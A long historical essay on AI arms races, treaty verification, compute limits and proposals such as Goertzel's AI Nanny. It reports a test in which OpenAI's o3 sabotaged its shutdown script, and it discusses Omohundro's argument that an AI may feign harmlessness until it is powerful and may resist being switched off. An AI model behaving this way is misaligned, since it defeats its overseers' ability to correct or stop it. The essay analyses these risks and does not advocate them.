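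A lead in research also takes time to become a lead in weapons, because somebody has to build and test what the AI designs. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Shulman and Armstrong thought an AI leader could keep its monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its own. They did not estimate the resources or deaths involved, which would depend on how quickly the leader could manufacture what its laboratories designed.

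### The danger of development itself

Shulman and Armstrong thought AI could cause a catastrophe during development, whereas governments fear nuclear weapons mostly because somebody might use them.

The Manhattan Project had one such scare, when its scientists considered whether a test might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a more formal study in 1946 supported this, though it came after the tests and would have been too late to prevent a disaster. Shulman and Armstrong concluded only that, because the calculated risk was so small, nobody had to choose between a decisive weapon and the survival of humanity, so history offers little evidence of how leaders would make that choice.

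They thought AI might force the choice on them. They relied partly on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal can achieve it better if it has more resources and can defend itself. A weak system might therefore do best by appearing harmless, and cause great harm only after it had improved itself and become powerful, so ordinary safety testing could miss the problem entirely.

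Shulman and Armstrong thought that a centralised project with plenty of time could very probably avoid the danger by abandoning risky lines of development for safer ones. A race might take away that time, and they described several ways in which speed could make development less safe. More computing power lets AI systems think faster or run as many more copies, which accelerates research but makes detailed human supervision impossible. If a system worked a thousand times faster than a person, it would produce about six weeks of new work in the hour a supervisor spent checking what it had already done. It would also have to make a wide range of decisions without asking anyone. For this it would need very general methods of deciding, which make its behaviour harder to predict and constrain.

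They also expected a race to favour the competitors who are most optimistic about the risk or care least about it, because they will accept designs that others reject. Even if governments estimate the risk correctly on average, the fastest may be the one that underestimates it most.

Shulman and Armstrong called this a first-pass analysis, and it leaves out some cases in which safety and speed go together. A general has little use for a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and engineers who can't tell what their system will do may waste months on faults. Competition would encourage a project to fix such problems. It would give the project much less incentive to guard against a system that behaves well throughout development and fails only once it is powerful, because the project would not discover the fault until it had won.

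### More to gain and harder to check

Nuclear deterrence had been stable, nuclear powers protected their allies, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought that one more nuclear power was a worry but not an overwhelming one, whereas an AI project close to an intelligence explosion would threaten every state, through either an accident or domination by whoever controlled it. Governments would thus have a much stronger reason to sign an AI agreement than they had to sign the nuclear ones.

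Governments would also have to give up more under a ban on superhuman AI. Drexler had already pointed to the benefits of each small advance, and Shulman and Armstrong added that superhuman AI might greatly improve human health and wealth and help with problems such as climate change. They thought governments would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks before banning it. They were more hopeful about an agreement that let development continue under stricter safety rules and shared the benefits among all the powers.

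Sharing would reduce the temptation to cheat. In the two-team example at the start, if sharing raised the value of a rival's safe AI from 0.2 to 0.6, a team facing a careful rival would no longer gain by rushing once the chance of disaster reached 20%, instead of 40%. But a government would have to believe that the winner would share even though nobody could force it to.

Checking compliance looked very difficult. Shulman and Armstrong, like Drexler, thought AI research lacked the rare materials that make a nuclear weapons programme detectable. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout the territory of every participating state, which would be extraordinarily intrusive. There was also little experience with verification outside the nuclear field. Baker counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two other major arms-control agreements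 since the Second World War that have them. One covers chemical weapons. The other covers conventional forces in Europe, and its parties have abandoned it.

Punishment was a separate problem, because a country that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a secret project before it finished, and their chance of doing so would depend on how long it took. If they had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they would have about a 71% chance of finding a two-year project in time, but only a 26% chance of finding a six-month one. The other parties would then have to stop the project in whatever time remained.

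### Help from early AI

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might make control possible. If those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, the leading powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else and take the later steps slowly.

This policing would begin only after somebody had won the first part of the race. Competitors would still be tempted to hurry, perhaps more than before, because the winner would also get to police the world. The plan also assumes that the first system is safe enough to rely on, though its makers may have built it in a hurry. The police might also abuse their power. Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that a national monopoly could become permanent, possibly as a totalitarian state. A winner that enforced safety rules might therefore prevent extinction but create such a state. Shulman and Armstrong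 considered extinction especially serious because it would also deny existence to all future generations.

Better technology could also help rivals check each other before anyone had won the race. A reader who discussed Shulman's argument online reported that Shulman had suggested lie detection and other advanced transparency technologies, though the reader doubted that governments would tolerate them. Lie detection would suit AI arms control unusually well, since inspectors mainly want to know what a limited number of skilled people are working on. But it would have to be extremely reliable. A test that wrongly accused 2% of honest people would produce twenty false alarms for every thousand honest scientists, and a government might train the few offenders to pass it.

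### The model they announced

Shulman and Armstrong planned to analyse the race with a game-theoretic model. The risk of an accidental catastrophe in it would depend on:

- the number of competitors
- the amount of random noise in development times
- the exchange rate between risk and speed
- the strength of the competitors' preferences for developing safe AI first

A project gains less by taking risks when random noise largely decides who finishes first. The exchange rate is how much time a project saves by accepting a given increase in risk. If safety precautions delay a project by only a few days, it has little reason to skip them, however much it wants to win.

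None of these parameters describes inspections or how quickly ideas spread between projects. The model could therefore help explain why competitors would need a treaty, but not predict whether they would keep it. The parameters also do not require the competitors to be states. One reader who commented on the published abstract asked whether a corporate arms race deserved attention too, and mentioned IBM. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a finished race model in 2013.

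### Two American objections

In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor John McGinnis (2010) agreed that verification would be hard and concluded that governments should not attempt a ban. He was replying mainly to Bill Joy, and argued that if the United States gave up AI alone, it would only encourage rogue states to develop it. He thought a global agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, where Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to make such states comply. He expected AI to be even harder to control because there are many routes to it. "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage," he wrote, and he called verifying a global ban a "nonstarter".

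He was especially critical of Joy's proposed oath for scientists. He argued that many would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears, and that governments that wanted better weapons would not let their scientists keep it. Private industry would pay others to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply might fail, because nobody can predict which discoveries will eventually lead to powerful AI.

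McGinnis wanted the American government to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not use its autonomy to endanger people. The programme would start small, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists awarding grants much as the National Institutes of Health does for medical research. If friendly AI kept a head start in computing power, it could help guard against more dangerous systems.

McGinnis and Shulman agreed about most of the practical difficulties but reached different conclusions, largely because they disagreed about how dangerous AI was. McGinnis considered the fear of extinction overblown because it rests on the assumption that machines will share the human will to power. He thought mere indifference to human welfare was easier to fix, since programmers could make a system give weight to human values. On that view, the world loses little without a treaty. If the fix is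 harder than he thought, his grants would finance one more competitor, whose safeguards might slow it down while others went ahead without any.

His remark about the garage also seems inconsistent with his own forecast. He expected AI to become possible partly because computers would match the human brain's processing capacity, probably between 2025 and 2030. If powerful AI needs a certain amount of computing power, inspectors may be able to look for the computers even if they can't watch every researcher. McGinnis did allow for some change, saying that prohibitions were certain to fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics".

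Cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, gave a similar answer when Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with them. Somebody asked whether the government might try to prevent human-level or more advanced AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would build such AI first. Chalmers added that this reasoning might lead to an arms race, because the American government would consider its own advanced AI risky but China's far riskier.

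An informal conversation is weak evidence of what a government would do, but it does show how naturally people trained to think about national rivalry reach the conclusion that Shulman and Armstrong feared. The West Point objection applies to a country that stops alone. Chinese officers could say the same about American AI, which would put the two countries in the position of the two hasty teams. A treaty is meant to solve this problem, so the objection counts against a treaty only if the two sides can't check that it is working.

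### From a garage to a data centre

Since McGinnis wrote, the most advanced AI has become too demanding to develop in a garage. Developers now train leading systems on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, in data centres that need large amounts of power and cooling. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors can look for these chips and data centres, much as they look for uranium and plutonium.

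The most detailed attempt to use this is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress towards AI that is much better than people at every intellectual task until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no permission, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. This is a severe limit, since by the proposal's own estimates the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train.

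To enforce it, governments would trace chips through the supply chain, using company reports, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing AI systems or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access at first, but the coalition would try to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips to replace some inspections.

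Under the sixteen-chip rule, a group of sixteen chips could reach 10²² operations in about eighteen days but would need almost five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for training. A cheat could hide many such groups and combine their work. Sixty groups would reach the limit in about a month if they worked together perfectly, though slow connections between the sites would make this harder. The chips would cost some $30 million, which a government could easily afford. The coalition would therefore need to account for nearly all the chips in the world, including those sold before the agreement began.

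A second study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), found that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The prospects were much worse for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons that contain AI, because few states would let a rival examine them. McGinnis had claimed that nobody could ever verify an AI agreement, because anyone could do the research anywhere. The results of both studies undermine that claim, though the studies aren't wholly independent, since Aaron Scher worked on both.

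The claim could become true again, because as researchers find better training methods, developers can produce equally capable systems with less computation. If the amount required halved every year, a system that once needed 10²⁷ operations would need slightly less than 10²⁴ after ten years, and a project could build it without crossing the legal limit. After another ten years it would need less than 10²¹, and the project would not need permission.

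Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban would slow improvements in training methods, but inspectors would again have to find out what scientists were working on, which Shulman and Armstrong considered intrusive. How long counting chips can delay superintelligence depends on whether the research ban works. They acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the agreement, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

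An agreement would also need to cover more than the two leading powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates support the West Point objection to stopping alone, but they suggest that an agreement between the two governments would remove most of the immediate competition.

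### The case against a treaty with China

Opponents of AI arms control doubt that inspections would matter, however good they were. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to sign a treaty and break it. American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese government would make sure that its own companies ignored them. China is also behind in the most advanced AI models and chips, so it would benefit from anything that slowed the leader. As one precedent, Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to respond to.

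The German example is a serious warning for any treaty that relies mainly on detection. Shulman and Armstrong had worried that a violator might become too powerful to punish. Germany was still weak when it began violating the Treaty of Versailles, and other countries let it grow strong.

Dodge and Hochberg's technical objections are less convincing. They argue that chips, trained models, engineers and electricity are unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. The same AI model might write a legal document in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it. The example is a good objection to a treaty on how people may use AI, but Scher and colleagues propose to limit the training of new systems, which takes many chips and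 a good deal of time.

Their own policy also requires governments to keep track of chips. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and remote access to chips in other countries. They note that smugglers and cloud services already get around the rules. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. If American officials can't find such shipments, treaty inspectors may miss them too. But inspectors would have some advantages, because a treaty could require both countries to report their chips and let inspectors in.

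Export controls can be useful even if some chips are smuggled through, since every chip that China fails to obtain slows it down a little. But a treaty to prevent a catastrophe may fail because of a single hidden project. Training methods that need fewer chips would make smuggling more dangerous, because a smaller smuggled supply would be enough for such a project.

Dodge and Hochberg recommend that the United States move as quickly as possible. That makes sense if the main danger is a Chinese lead, but it does not protect anyone from an accident in an American laboratory. They are aware that AI systems can resist control, and they cite a Palisade Research test of OpenAI's o3 model. Without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. With the instruction, it still got around the shutdown in seven. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason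 to stop the technology from spreading, but it is at least as good a reason for the leading country to slow down.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors raise the milder objection that traditional arms control is a form of agreement badly suited to AGI. They suggest new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses.

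### What inspectors would learn

Even governments that want an agreement may refuse the inspections it needs. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also act as spies. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

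*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this history to examine a more modest AI agreement than the MIRI proposal. The United States and China would declare every large training run in advance and allow monitoring, but neither would have to stop training. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how heavily they were used. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret military work and how a company trains its best systems.

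Better monitoring technology does not necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a general trade-off in arms control: states need information about their rivals to check compliance, but they can also use that information against them. Daley thinks AI makes this trade-off worse. If AI can extract more secrets from the same records, a government will release fewer of them. Its rival then becomes less certain that the government is complying, opponents of the treaty demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Shulman and Armstrong did not take this into account when they hoped that early AI might help with enforcement.

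Harack and colleagues suggest a technical way to verify compliance without revealing sensitive records. Companies would install verification hardware in their data centres, and the two sides would build another data centre that both had checked. Computers there could analyse the records and report only whether a site had followed the rules. Daley considers it still a conjecture that such a system could keep secrets from a determined state, but engineers could test this before anyone signed a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory begin such work, with Nvidia's help. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks there will be less time than that for AI.

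He also insists that inspectors monitor systems during training. If they discover an illegal system only after its makers have trained and copied it, they can tell the other parties but can't help them prevent it. This is a more practical version of Shulman and Armstrong's deadline. A large training run gives inspectors some time because it uses many chips and a lot of power before the system is finished. Newer methods that improve a system's answers by letting it compute for longer after training could add capabilities without such a run.

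Daley's agreement works only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading country that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival. The huge military gap that Shulman and Armstrong feared would therefore make a treaty more attractive to the country behind and less attractive to the one ahead, unless the leading country also feared losing control of its own AI.

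## Proposals for delay and shared control, 2010–2013

A conventional treaty needs rival governments to inspect each other's laboratories. Between 2010 and 2013, several writers looked for ways to delay AGI or share control of it that relied less on such inspections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had the most ambitious idea, which was to build a limited AGI to do the policing.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

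In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) shared Drexler's doubts about relinquishment. Ray Kurzweil hoped people would give up only the most dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel thought regulators were too slow to enforce even that. He expected advancing technology to let ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. He was also sceptical of Yudkowsky's plan to build a "Friendly AI", a vastly superhuman system that would keep its concern for people while rewriting itself, because nobody had any idea how to build one.

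He therefore suggested a stopgap. The AI Nanny would be only mildly superhuman, by which he meant roughly as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems throughout the world and control a huge force of robots, as well as robot factories and self-driving cars. Its makers would program it to:

- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
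- help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand
- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals
- keep its original goals, and not increase its own intelligence quickly
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The Nanny would delay an intelligence explosion by stopping anyone else from starting one and by not starting one itself, while researchers worked out how to bring one about safely. Goertzel admitted that 200 years was a somewhat arbitrary figure, and thought people could launch the Nanny again if they still weren't ready. In a journal paper the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a version that would prevent the explosion forever. ("Singularity" was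 a common name for the upheaval that people expected an intelligence explosion to cause.) The paper was a reply to Chalmers, who had suggested that if the explosion didn't happen in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or machines had chosen not to pursue it.

Goertzel thought researchers could build the Nanny within a couple of decades with an effort like the Manhattan Project. He saw two ways to put it in charge. One party could install it without anyone else's permission, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the risks. An open, international and democratic project would also make the developers less likely to secretly program the Nanny to obey only them.

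Neither route avoids the problem of rivalry. Governments that trusted each other enough to put one machine in charge of the world could probably also agree to inspections, which would demand much less of them. If one country built a Nanny alone, its rivals would see an attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage and would have good reason to build their own first or to attack. One reader of the essay objected that other teams would be building AGI at the same time and the Nanny might not be the most powerful system to emerge. To prevent this, its makers would have to finish first, so they would face the same pressure as everyone else to neglect safety.

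The makers would also face much of the technical problem that Goertzel hoped to postpone. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel thought the hardest of these was preserving a system's goals while it radically redesigned itself, which a Nanny that did not redesign itself would avoid. That is a fair reply, but the makers would still have to specify the goals correctly. To follow the rule about majorities, for example, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. The rule about listening to suggestions is supposed to catch mistakes, but Goertzel conceded that the Nanny might misinterpret that rule too. He answered "Oops" to an imagined critic who asked what would happen if somebody discovered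 a fatal flaw after the launch.

Goertzel was probably too quick to dismiss Omohundro's argument about resources and self-defence, which he thought applied only to an AI competing with others of similar ability. Omohundro's example in *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It resists anyone who tries to unplug it, even if it has no competitors, because an unplugged robot wins no games. A Nanny with orders to keep control for 200 years would have a similar reason to stop people from switching it off early.

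### Why investors might finance a disaster

In another chapter of the same book, James Miller, an economist at Smith College, considered a company that builds AGI for profit, unlike the Nanny's builders, who would be trying to prevent a catastrophe. He assumed only three possible outcomes. The company could fail and lose its investors' money, build a profitable AGI and make them rich, or build an AGI that starts an intelligence explosion and makes money worthless. The explosion might kill everyone or create a utopia in which nobody's earlier wealth matters. Miller also assumed that investors are self-interested and too small to affect what the company does.

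Such an investor chooses between the company's shares and a government bond. The shares do better if the company gets rich, and the bond does better if the company fails. Both are worthless after an explosion, so the investor ignores that possibility. If *r* is the chance of riches and *u* the chance of failure, the investor cares only about *r*/(*r* + *u*), the chance of riches given that money keeps its value.

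Miller compared two research plans. The first has a 50% chance of riches, a 50% chance of failure and no chance of an explosion. The second has a 1% chance of riches, a 1% chance of failure and a 98% chance of an explosion. If *r* is the chance of riches and *u* the chance of failure, *r*/(*r* + *u*) is one half in both plans, so they are equally attractive to investors, even if the explosion would kill those investors.

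A company could even attract more money by becoming more dangerous. Suppose it has a 98% chance of failure, a 1% chance of riches and a 1% chance of an explosion. Investors who leave explosions out of the calculation see one chance in 99 of a profit. If the company adopts a method that turns half its failures into explosions, they see one chance in 50.

Miller also argued that a company might deliberately avoid methods of making AGI friendly so that investors could expect their money back. His argument assumes the company can decide, after building an AGI, whether to allow an intelligence explosion. The company couldn't convincingly promise to settle for profits if the explosion would create a utopia, since everyone, including its investors, would prefer the utopia. The promise would be easy to believe if the explosion would cause extinction.

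The economist Robin Hanson replied in the same book that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely. They require a single company to develop an entire AGI in one go and transform the world before anyone can react. Hanson also thought a private company was more likely than a publicly traded one to attempt something so ambitious. Controlling shareholders run 83.2% of private American companies, and they can influence the outcome and would probably take the end of money into account. This is a strong reply to the investor argument, though even a controlling shareholder who fears death may give little weight to the deaths of everyone else. Miller's calculation also shows only that investors might not stop a deadly plan, not that managers and engineers would choose one.

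Miller's argument about competition does not depend on shareholders. He imagined a person who finds a book for summoning genies and must decide how powerful to make one. A genie with too little power is useless and one with too much destroys the world, but nobody knows how much is too much. The person then learns that others have the same book and will summon their genies at the same moment. If genies are naturally strong, somebody else will probably destroy the world anyway. The person's choice therefore matters mostly if genies are naturally weak, and in that case it makes sense to use more power.

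Suppose that AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that an easily built AGI also easily gets out of control. If AGI is easy, each of nine companies has an independent 20% chance of destroying the world, so the chance of surviving all nine is only about 13%. If AGI is hard, none of them can destroy the world. A tenth company's choice matters only if the world survives the other nine. If the company considers only that case, it should put the chance that AGI is easy at about 12%, rather than 50%. This lower estimate encourages it to build a more powerful system, and its rivals can reason the same way. The effect disappears if one company's AGI gets out of control only when all the others' do.

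The tenth company assumes its rivals will be reckless, and it would have less reason to take risks if it could persuade them to be more careful. Competition can also discourage risk, because several successful companies would have to share the market. Miller could not say which effect would be stronger for companies. He concluded that competition would clearly increase the risks taken by military rivals that would suffer greatly if only the enemy succeeded.

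He described such rivals in his book *Singularity Rising* and posted extracts in the comments on Brian Tomasik's LessWrong essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. In one scenario, an American president rejects mutual monitoring with China because each side would show the other a fake project and continue the real one in secret. In another, the president believes that China's AGI has a 20% chance of exterminating humanity. He cannot locate the project, so he orders a nuclear attack on the whole country to give his own team another decade to work on safety. The second scenario is far-fetched, but it is a useful warning that a government can start a war over AGI even when it cares a great deal about safety.

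Miller doubted that regulation would work because programmers could work in secret, advanced countries would not want to burden their own research, and governments had failed to cooperate on climate change. Like Yudkowsky, he put more hope in a charity such as the Singularity Institute, which might build a friendly AGI itself or make safe methods cheaper for others.

### Regulating chip factories

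In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the essayist Gwern Branwen considered whether governments could slow progress in computing by regulating chip factories, which are huge and therefore harder to hide than programmers. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every few years. Branwen was mainly interested in delaying brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which many people considered untrustworthy and dangerous. Emulation would need enormous computing power, whereas programmers might design an AGI that needed much less, so slowing chip progress would make a designed AGI more likely to come first. An international body such as the UN Security Council might withdraw subsidies from chip research, regulate it or penalise it.

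Branwen argued that regulating chip manufacturers was feasible because the industry was concentrated. Fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips. In 2012, twenty manufacturers could make chips to an old standard, but only five could make the most advanced ones. Factories were also becoming more expensive. Intel spent about $3 billion on one in 2007, and Taiwan's TSMC was spending more than $9 billion on another by 2012. If manufacturers tried to escape regulation by building many small factories, they would lose economies of scale and each chip would cost more. The higher cost would also slow progress, which is what the regulators would want.

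Factory costs have since risen more slowly than some people expected. Branwen quotes an estimate that they would double every three years, which would have brought Intel's $3 billion to about $120 billion by 2023. That year, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) put the cost of a new state-of-the-art factory, including the research behind its manufacturing process, at up to $20 billion. Few companies can afford even that, so Branwen's point about concentration holds up well. Concentration also weakens Yudkowsky's objection to unanimous strategies. If five manufacturers each had a 99% chance of complying, all of them would comply about 95% of the time. But they would be unlikely to comply without their governments' support, and a government that wanted to win an AGI race would be reluctant to restrict its own factories.

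Regulation of this kind would delay everyone, so a careful team would not fall behind a reckless one. But chips already in use would keep working, and a project that found a more efficient method could still go ahead. Branwen also pointed out that the delay would do harm, because slower economic growth leads to deaths and poorer countries would lose access to cheap processors. He claimed only that governments could probably slow chip production, not that they should.

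### How a survey judged the options

Kaj Sotala of MIRI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared many of these proposals in a survey that MIRI first released in 2013. In the journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), they argue that a proposal that makes some AGIs safe must also make most or nearly all of the others safe, or prevent them from doing much harm.

They included regulation among the five most promising approaches for the medium term. The others were merging people with machines, confining AGIs, building AGIs that only answer questions, and giving AGIs deliberate weaknesses in motivation. They did not include relinquishment or an AI Nanny. But they thought governments were unlikely to regulate AGI soon, because most academics did not consider it a serious threat and legislation tends to lag behind technology.

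Some of the regulatory proposals were fairly modest. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox had suggested review boards like those that oversee university medical research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. The judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Such a board could stop an American project but not a foreign one, so it would be insufficient by the survey's standard.

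Grant Wilson had proposed a treaty that Sotala and Yampolskiy considered possibly the most detailed plan yet for regulating AGI. A body of experts would decide whether AGI, or some other dangerous line of research, had reached a "reasonable level of concern". If it had, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The treaty would also set up ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring for abuse of dangerous technologies and oversight of scientific publications. It could start with light obligations and become stricter as the danger grew, which might make states more willing to sign it than an immediate ban. The plan relies on experts to recognise the danger in time, but Sotala and Yampolskiy found so much disagreement about when AGI would arrive that they doubted expertise in AI made such predictions reliable.

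Sotala and Yampolskiy also considered Hanson's suggestion that people should concentrate on making AGIs obey the law and respect property. If AGIs had their own reasons to uphold the legal system, people might live among them much as retired people live on their savings. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that somebody would have to enforce the law against powerful AGIs, and people could not do this without help from AGIs that were already safe.

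### Tomasik on governments and hostility

Tomasik, who wrote for the Foundational Research Institute, an organisation concerned with preventing suffering, was more interested in the hostility that drives a race. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013), he wrote that there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first. He expected the American military to take over any private project that came close, because AGI would threaten national security, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He allowed three exceptions: an intelligence explosion might surprise everyone, the developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country where no government could seize their work. One LessWrong reader added that governments might not notice in time.

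Tomasik revised the essay until February 2016. The later version cites the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the American government can achieve technical breakthroughs. He may have added these examples because a LessWrong reader doubted that governments were good at innovative software. He did add a 2015 remark by Sam Altman that governments would probably have more resources than any private company once they became serious. Companies have so far kept control of the leading projects, but Tomasik's prediction was about what governments would do as AGI came close.

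He expected hostility between governments to make them take more risks, use AGI as a weapon and leave their enemies' interests out of its goals. His remedies therefore went well beyond arms control:

- stronger international institutions and, in the long run, some form of global government
- better treaties against the spread of dangerous technologies, and better verification
- research on what causes arms races and how to prevent them
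- more trade, democracy and tolerance between nations

The last item addresses the motive for racing most directly. Tomasik observed that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, they would have no reason to race. In the two-team example at the start, this means raising the value of a rival's safe AI to 1, the same as one's own. Hurrying against a careful rival is then not worthwhile if it carries any risk of disaster. Attitudes between great powers change slowly, though, and Tomasik recognised that many people already work for world peace, so a little extra money might not achieve much. He thought MIRI's technical research probably had a higher expected value.

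He found little reason in history for optimism about treaties. In a passage that may also be a later addition, he quotes the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms-control agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States wanted when it signed and could make while the agreement lasted. Greenwood thought limits on how many warheads existing missiles could carry had possibly held back some Soviet programmes. In 1990 he added that the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles was arguably more significant, but it too had restricted only one use of a known technology.

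If the pattern holds for AGI, a treaty will work only when the leading state does not much want to build AGI. That might happen, since a government that thinks AGI is likely to kill its own people has a reason not to want it. Greenwood's finding also doesn't cover agreements that begin to matter after a government changes its mind. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, became much more interested in them in the 1980s, and remained a party until 2002. An AGI treaty signed decades in advance could have a similar effect. Tomasik cites the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successful precedents, although the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme makes the first doubtful.

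### Whether talk of a race would start one

A friend warned Tomasik that governments might begin racing earlier if they learned to take the idea seriously, leaving less time for safety research. This would be an information hazard, a harm that comes from people knowing true information. Tomasik saw Chalmers's conversation at West Point as a reason for concern, because the people there had readily concluded that the United States could not risk holding back. Before he posted the essay, he had two private conversations about whether to publish it. A reader still asked why he had posted the idea when it was unsettled whether anyone should discuss it publicly.

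On balance, Tomasik thought there was little risk that openly discussing an AGI arms race would help cause one. Popular films had already made powerful AI familiar, so nobody could keep the basic idea secret. Governments also can't develop ways to verify limits on a technology unless they know what it is. He noted that analysts of other arms races rarely worry about causing them, but admitted that this was weak evidence, because the people most worried would say nothing in public. If open discussion proved dangerous, he thought people could promote international cooperation on other grounds without mentioning AGI.

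He was also unsure that government involvement would be worse than private development. Two governments can negotiate, and because they deal with each other repeatedly, each can respond if the other breaks a promise. A dozen private developers might find it impossible to coordinate. Public warnings might encourage those developers to hurry, but might also persuade governments to suspend private projects.

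When several people could release the same information, the one who most underestimates the harm is likely to do it first. Tomasik used the usual name for this problem, the unilateralist's curse. If ten people each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication was safe, the chance that at least one would publish would be about 65%. Asking others first, as he did, helps only if those consulted do not share the mistake.

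His best argument for speaking openly was that if governments began to think about AGI decades before anyone could build it, they could try negotiating first and would not fall far behind if the talks failed. Researchers also seemed to be publishing most of their work, so a country that waited could still learn from others. Both advantages shrink as AGI approaches. A government that first hears of the race when its rival seems months from winning has much less time to negotiate and is given more reason to panic.

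## The 2013 race model and how its results are derived

Tomasik worried about how governments would behave once they heard of a race. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race and calculated how safely the competitors would work, depending on how much they knew about their own and each other's abilities. A reader can rebuild the whole model with algebra and a little calculus.

The Future of Humanity Institute published "Racing to the Precipice" as an eight-page technical report in October 2013. The paper completes the model that Shulman and Armstrong had announced two years earlier, but omits the random noise in development times that they had planned to include. MIRI dates the journal version, in *AI & Society*, to July 2015. The printed issue followed in 2016, so later writers usually give that year. Armstrong and colleagues added a caution to the journal abstract about whether the results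 would hold in more realistic models.

Later researchers have often started from this model. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used it to study a promise by AI companies to donate much of any enormous profits. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, added luck to the race. A journal version is Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites the 2013 model on how a large prize for arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

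### What the teams choose and what they receive

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which Bova and colleagues describe as how fast it could develop AI, given its talent, money and other resources, if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.

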